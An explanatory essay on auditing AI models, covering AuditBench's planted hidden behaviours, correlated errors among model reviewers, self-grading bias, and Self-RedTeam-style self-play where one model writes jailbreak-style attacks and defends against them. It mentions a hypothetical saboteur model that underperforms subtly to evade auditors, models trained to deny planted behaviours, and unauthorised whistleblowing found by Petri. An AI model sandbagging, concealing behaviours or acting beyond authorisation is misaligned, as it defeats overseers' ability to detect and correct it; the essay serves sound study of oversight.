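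On the other hand, a natural failure may show up in most conversations, and nobody has trained the model to deny it. The method used to plant a behaviour also makes a large difference to how often agents find it. Averaged over all tools, agents found the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2% of the hardest. It isn't clear which group is more like a model with a natural failure.

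The scoring can also undercount what an agent finds. The AuditBench models still have whatever flaws the original Llama model had, and an agent gets no credit for reporting them.

A bug in some of AuditBench's training data taught several models to write the user's next reply after finishing their own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this when they had another model scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours nobody had planted. The invented replies appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

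Nobody had intended this failure or knew to look for it, so it is closer to a real failure than the planted behaviours are. It was also very common. The scan flagged other oddities that the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce, and these might have included a rare but serious side effect.

Auditing agents have also found behaviours in real models that nobody planted. Petri elicited unauthorised whistleblowing, and Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming agent found that Claude models sometimes drift into blissful spiritual language in long conversations. These discoveries can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because there is no list of what the agents overlooked.

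A test with planted failures comes with a list of what there is to find, but the list includes only failures that someone has imagined. Such tests may also favour failures that are visible in a single conversation. A model that sabotaged its work by doing it slightly badly could make every mistake look honest, so an auditor would have to compare its average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively. Although averages had hidden the evidence in their own test, they might be the only way to detect a saboteur this careful.

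## Can a model find its own failures?

Developers often choose an auditing agent closely related to its target, as Anthropic did when it used Mythos 5 to examine the models that followed it. A narrow search misses failures because it covers too little. A self-audit can also miss them because the training that caused a failure may affect which tests the model thinks of and how it judges the results.

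Suppose training has taught a model to sound more certain about medicines than the evidence supports. When the model searches for its own failures, it may not test for overconfidence, because its training has made confident answers its norm. If a test brings out such an answer anyway, the same model may grade it as a good one. A more varied search would help with the choice of tests but not with the grading.

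### Two reviewers and one set of failures

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of a model's failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same failures, both miss 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general,

share missed by both = (share the first misses) × (share of *those* that the second also misses)

The second reviewer's overall record doesn't determine the last factor, as these examples show. The first reviewer misses 20% in every row.

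| Second reviewer | Misses overall | Misses among those the first missed | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Equally good, with partly shared misses | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| A copy with identical misses | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Worse but independent | 40% | 40% | 8% |

The reviewer in the last row misses twice as many failures as the copy but is much more useful as a second reviewer. So a developer who always picks the most capable model as auditor could end up with a worse audit.

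Reviewers can also miss the same failures because some failures are hard to find. Suppose every reviewer catches the same easy half of the failures and independently misses 40% of the other half. Each reviewer misses 20% of all failures, but two reviewers both miss 8%, compared with 4% if their misses were fully independent. Four reviewers all miss 1.28%, eight times the 0.16% expected under full independence. Sharing more errors than independence predicts therefore doesn't prove that reviewers have the same blind spots, but it does mean that adding reviewers helps less than a calculation assuming independence suggests.

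### Models that make the same mistakes

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) tested four models from three companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on the same 2,737 warnings from programs that scan code for vulnerabilities. Each model decided which warnings were real. All four misjudged the same 574 warnings. If each model had made mistakes independently at its own rate, all four would have misjudged about 120.

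Almost half of the shared errors came from one repository, where the code looks vulnerable and the official labels may be wrong. Without that repository, all four models were wrong about 309 warnings, 4.8 times the roughly 65 expected. Differences in difficulty could explain this excess, because it is smaller than the one in the example above, where the reviewers had nothing in common except the difficulty of the task.

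The models also investigated in similar ways. Dar sorted their steps into kinds of behaviour, such as reading the flagged code or tracing where data came from, and compared how often each kind appeared. The similarity was 0.58 between two different models working on the same warning, but only 0.29 for one model working on two different warnings. All four models used the same tools under the same step limit, which probably explains some of the similarity between them.

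Even models that reached opposite verdicts had usually investigated in much the same way. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but only one concluded that the code was vulnerable. Dar infers that the errors came more from judgement than from investigation. If so, a wider search wouldn't have prevented many of them.

Only 11% of the warnings were real, but each model called about half of all the warnings vulnerable, so most of the mistakes must have been false alarms. *Taxi* therefore gives better evidence that models wrongly flag the same things than that they overlook the same things.

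*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A hard question can make two models fail without leading them to the same answer, so difficulty alone is a weaker explanation for this agreement, although one wrong option may be more tempting than the rest. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both company and architecture.

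This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get independence by using a second strong model. It also fits the finding that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. A different model probably still adds more than another copy of the same model, but the developer has to measure how much.

### Correcting and grading their own work

A model can correct an error in a user's message yet leave the same error in its own answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models without special training in reasoning, inserting identical errors into either a user's message or the model's own partly written answer. The models corrected the errors much less often in their own answers. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and reports an average rate of 64.5%.

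Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could recognise the errors but usually didn't check for them. Tsui suggests that ordinary training examples rarely show someone making a mistake and then correcting it, whereas reinforcement learning rewards models for correcting their mistakes. Newer reasoning models may therefore have a smaller blind spot.

The errors in this experiment were planted, not caused by the models' own training. Presenting an answer as someone else's should help when a model can recognize an error but continues from it anyway. It can't help much if the model can't recognize that the answer is wrong.

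Models can also be biased when they grade. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. So a judge may be lenient towards similar models as well as itself.

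It's unclear how much this bias affects safety audits. Checking whether an assistant sent a private file leaves a judge far less room for taste than rating the quality of an essay. The bias is more worrying for failures such as flattery or subtle dishonesty, where the judge must decide what counts as acceptable.

### One model as attacker and defender

Some researchers go further than self-auditing and train a single model to attack itself and resist its own attacks. The best-known system is Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One round goes as follows:

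1. A program gives the model a harmful or harmless request and tells it to act as the attacker.
2. The attacker disguises a harmful request, or rewrites a harmless one so that it looks harmful.
3. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate judge decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
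5. Training updates a single set of weights using the rewards for both roles.

The attacker wins if it gets a harmful answer or makes the defender refuse a harmless request. The harmless requests are there to keep the defender from refusing everything.

The attacker's and defender's opposite rewards don't have to cancel out when they train the same weights, because each reward is applied only to the text the model wrote in that role. Liu and colleagues also normalise the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for letting one model learn both.

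By an embedding measure, Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a defender that never changed. The difference in tactics was larger. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, the attacker with the fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while Self-RedTeam never used any one tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. The effective number of tactics, which gives rare tactics less weight, was 4.6 for Self-RedTeam and 1.9 for the other attacker.

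This is good evidence that Self-RedTeam explored more widely, but it doesn't show that sharing weights helped. Self-RedTeam had both a changing defender and shared weights, while the comparison attacker had neither. A changing defender could explain the whole improvement, but it wasn't enough on its own, because self-play without written reasoning produced the least varied attacks of the three.

### What the guarantee requires

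Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the proof, an unsafe answer gives the defender a reward of −1 and any safe answer gives it at least 0.

Suppose the players are at an equilibrium but the defender would still answer one prompt unsafely. An attacker could send that prompt every time, giving the defender a reward of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward must be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

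The argument is correct, but it needs three strong assumptions. The judge must recognise every harmful answer. The game must reach an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say the theorem doesn't guarantee. The attacker must also be free to switch to any prompt that would work, however different it is from the attacker's usual prompts.

A fixated attacker does not meet this last condition. Training makes small changes to the attacks a model already writes, so it can stall when none of those changes help, even though a very different attack would succeed. An observer could mistake this stall for an equilibrium.

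The theorem doesn't show that the attacker will eventually try every kind of attack. Its proof assumes that the attacker could use any prompt, but doesn't require it to try any particular prompts during training. In a talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a member of the Self-RedTeam team went further and said that the game forces the attacker to "eventually cover the entire space of attacks".

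*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that a safe equilibrium may be useless. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no helpful answer would earn a positive reward, the defender can refuse everything and neither side would gain by changing strategy. The theory also allows an ideal defender that is both safe and helpful, so a developer can't tell which defender they have just from reaching an equilibrium.

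This criticism of the theorem is fair, but it is weaker when applied to the system. In Self-RedTeam's training, half of the requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them. After training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 96.3% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 95.6%.

### Do shared weights hold the attacker back?

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that sharing weights mixes up the two roles' goals and biases exploration. At the extreme, the attacker might refuse to write attacks. This can happen even before any self-play. Safety training made one Llama model refuse the attacker's job, so the researchers had to use a version with its refusals removed.

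AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as separate models. It rewards the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or an evasive answer to a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. If the attacker were instead rewarded whenever the defender did badly, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

Paulus and colleagues report that this produces a defender that is more helpful and harder to attack. But AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards and judge, so comparing the two systems can't show how much the separate weights matter.

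They also object to self-play with shared weights for a reason that doesn't depend on breadth. This training teaches the model that users will receive to write harmful attacks, and a model that can write them when given the right prompt is already unsafe to release as a defender.

La Malfa and colleagues try to explain mathematically why shared weights would weaken the attacker. Let *g*_A be the direction in which training would move the weights to help the attacker, and *g*_D the direction that would help the defender. After a small step of size η that helps the defender, the attacker's expected reward changes by about

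η × (*g*_A · *g*_D)

If the two directions are opposed, the product is negative and every improvement in the defender makes the attacker worse. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the roles don't interfere. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the directions conflict, so the model settles into "self-consistency", where its attacks and defences fit each other and the attacker stops looking for worse failures.

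Their argument therefore works only if the directions are substantially opposed, and opposite rewards alone don't guarantee that. The two roles have different instructions, so a large model may be able to learn a separate behaviour for each.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured the conflict between attackers and defenders with separate trainable weights by calculating how their updates would have affected a shared set of weights. On malicious prompts, the conflict was −0.005, about one standard error from zero. This result could easily be chance, though the paper treats it as a sign of a structural conflict. The measurement also gives little reason to think that such a small conflict would add up over many updates, although it could.

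The evidence from trained attackers is stronger. La Malfa and colleagues kept the original model frozen and gave each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. They tested the resulting attackers and those from Self-RedTeam on 100 harmful requests.

| Model size and opponent | Shared weights | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, against the original model | 18% | 35% |
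| 7 billion parameters, against the original model | 9% | 24% |
| 3 billion parameters, against the other method's defender | 6% | 17% |
| 7 billion parameters, against the other method's defender | 6% | 18% |

The separate attackers were clearly more successful, but it's less clear that they searched more widely. Their attacks had fewer words and phrases in common, but embedding similarity was slightly higher for two of the three model sizes and lower for the third. At the two smaller sizes, their attacks were about three to four times as long. The smallest shared-weight attacker often gave advice about improving the prompt instead of writing an attack, so part of its low score reflects a failure to follow instructions.

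Self-RedTeam also changed all of the model's weights during training, while the new method changed only the adapters. One of the adapter versions La Malfa and colleagues tried at 7 billion parameters collapsed and did very badly on nearly every test, so separate adapters aren't reliably better. At 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's defender did better on most tests of harmful requests. If shared weights do cause a problem, it may shrink as models grow.

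Separate weights don't prevent narrowing either. Tava's attacker and defender were different models from different companies, and the attacker still narrowed. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who used separate adapters, recommend choosing a defender from when the attacker's reward levels off, because further training risks fitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* trained a separate attacker against varied defenders, which addresses both shared weights and the lack of variety among opponents.

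To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train two versions of one system that differ only in whether the roles share weights, with the same changing defender, rewards and number of trainable weights. Sharing weights could plausibly handicap small attackers, but there is little evidence so far that it makes attackers explore more narrowly.

### Practising on failures of its own making

Later work has tried to make self-play more thorough by having the model return to its failures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, store harmful goals for which the attacker found no working attack, along with attacks that the defender failed to resist. They replay those with the highest priority:

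(1 − latest reward) + *c* × √(ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *N* is the number of stored items, *n* is how many times the model has replayed this item, and *c* controls how much to favour neglected items. The model therefore replays hard cases often, but it also returns to items it has seldom revisited. The program removes an item once the model does well enough on it.

Defender training reduced the success rates of six existing attack methods against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 38.6–94.5% to 1.3–3.0%. Other researchers developed these methods, so the protection wasn't limited to the model's own attacks. But the store can hold only goals from the training set and attacks the model has already written, so replay keeps the model from forgetting known problems but doesn't necessarily reveal new ones.

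*Position* (2026) proposes a more direct form of self-audit. A model receives a rule and writes a prompt that it predicts will make it break the rule. The same model is then run on that prompt, and training keeps the prompts that work. This is better than asking the model about its weaknesses, because the model can be wrong about how it would behave. However, the model still has to generate the prompt, and someone has to supply the rule.

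Computer programming offers a clear example of what can go wrong when a model sets its own tests. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), one model alternated between putting bugs into working programs and repairing them. It made four attempts to repair each bug, and it was rewarded most for creating bugs of intermediate difficulty. Automatic tests checked the repairs, so the model couldn't simply declare them correct.

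According to the conference summary of *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, the model could get better at fixing bugs it had generated while getting worse at fixing real ones. The tests could show whether a repair worked, but not whether a programmer would ever make the bug. A developer who saw only the model's results on its own bugs would have thought training was going well.

To address this, the researchers anchored the self-play to a collection of bugs from people and other models. A safety team could similarly collect failures from users, outside testers and unrelated models, and check whether self-auditing improves performance on those as well as on the failures the model invents.

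### Where real independence comes from

The right remedy depends on what the reviewers have in common. A fresh context removes the answer the model has just written, which should help with the self-correction blind spot. But the weights stay the same, so the new session may accept the same bad answers.

A different model may share fewer of these faults. Developers can measure how much it adds by planting failures and checking what share of the first model's misses it catches. In the earlier example, that share was 80% for an independent reviewer and zero for a copy. The result applies only to the kinds of failure planted, but it is more informative than the second model's overall score or which company made it.

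When there is a fact to check, such as whether a file left the mailbox, an ordinary program can judge more independently than a model because its result doesn't depend on how familiar the style of an answer is. However, someone has to decide what the program checks, and it will miss any failure that person didn't consider.

People outside the company can question that choice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so in October 2026 in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developer didn't intend.

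METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capabilities offer less protection as models get stronger, so a developer that credits its safeguards instead could stay confident for too long.

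METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Independent judgement is therefore worth much less without access to unpublished evidence, which the developer usually controls.

Outside reviewers can also have blind spots, especially if they rely on the same AI models as the developer. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.
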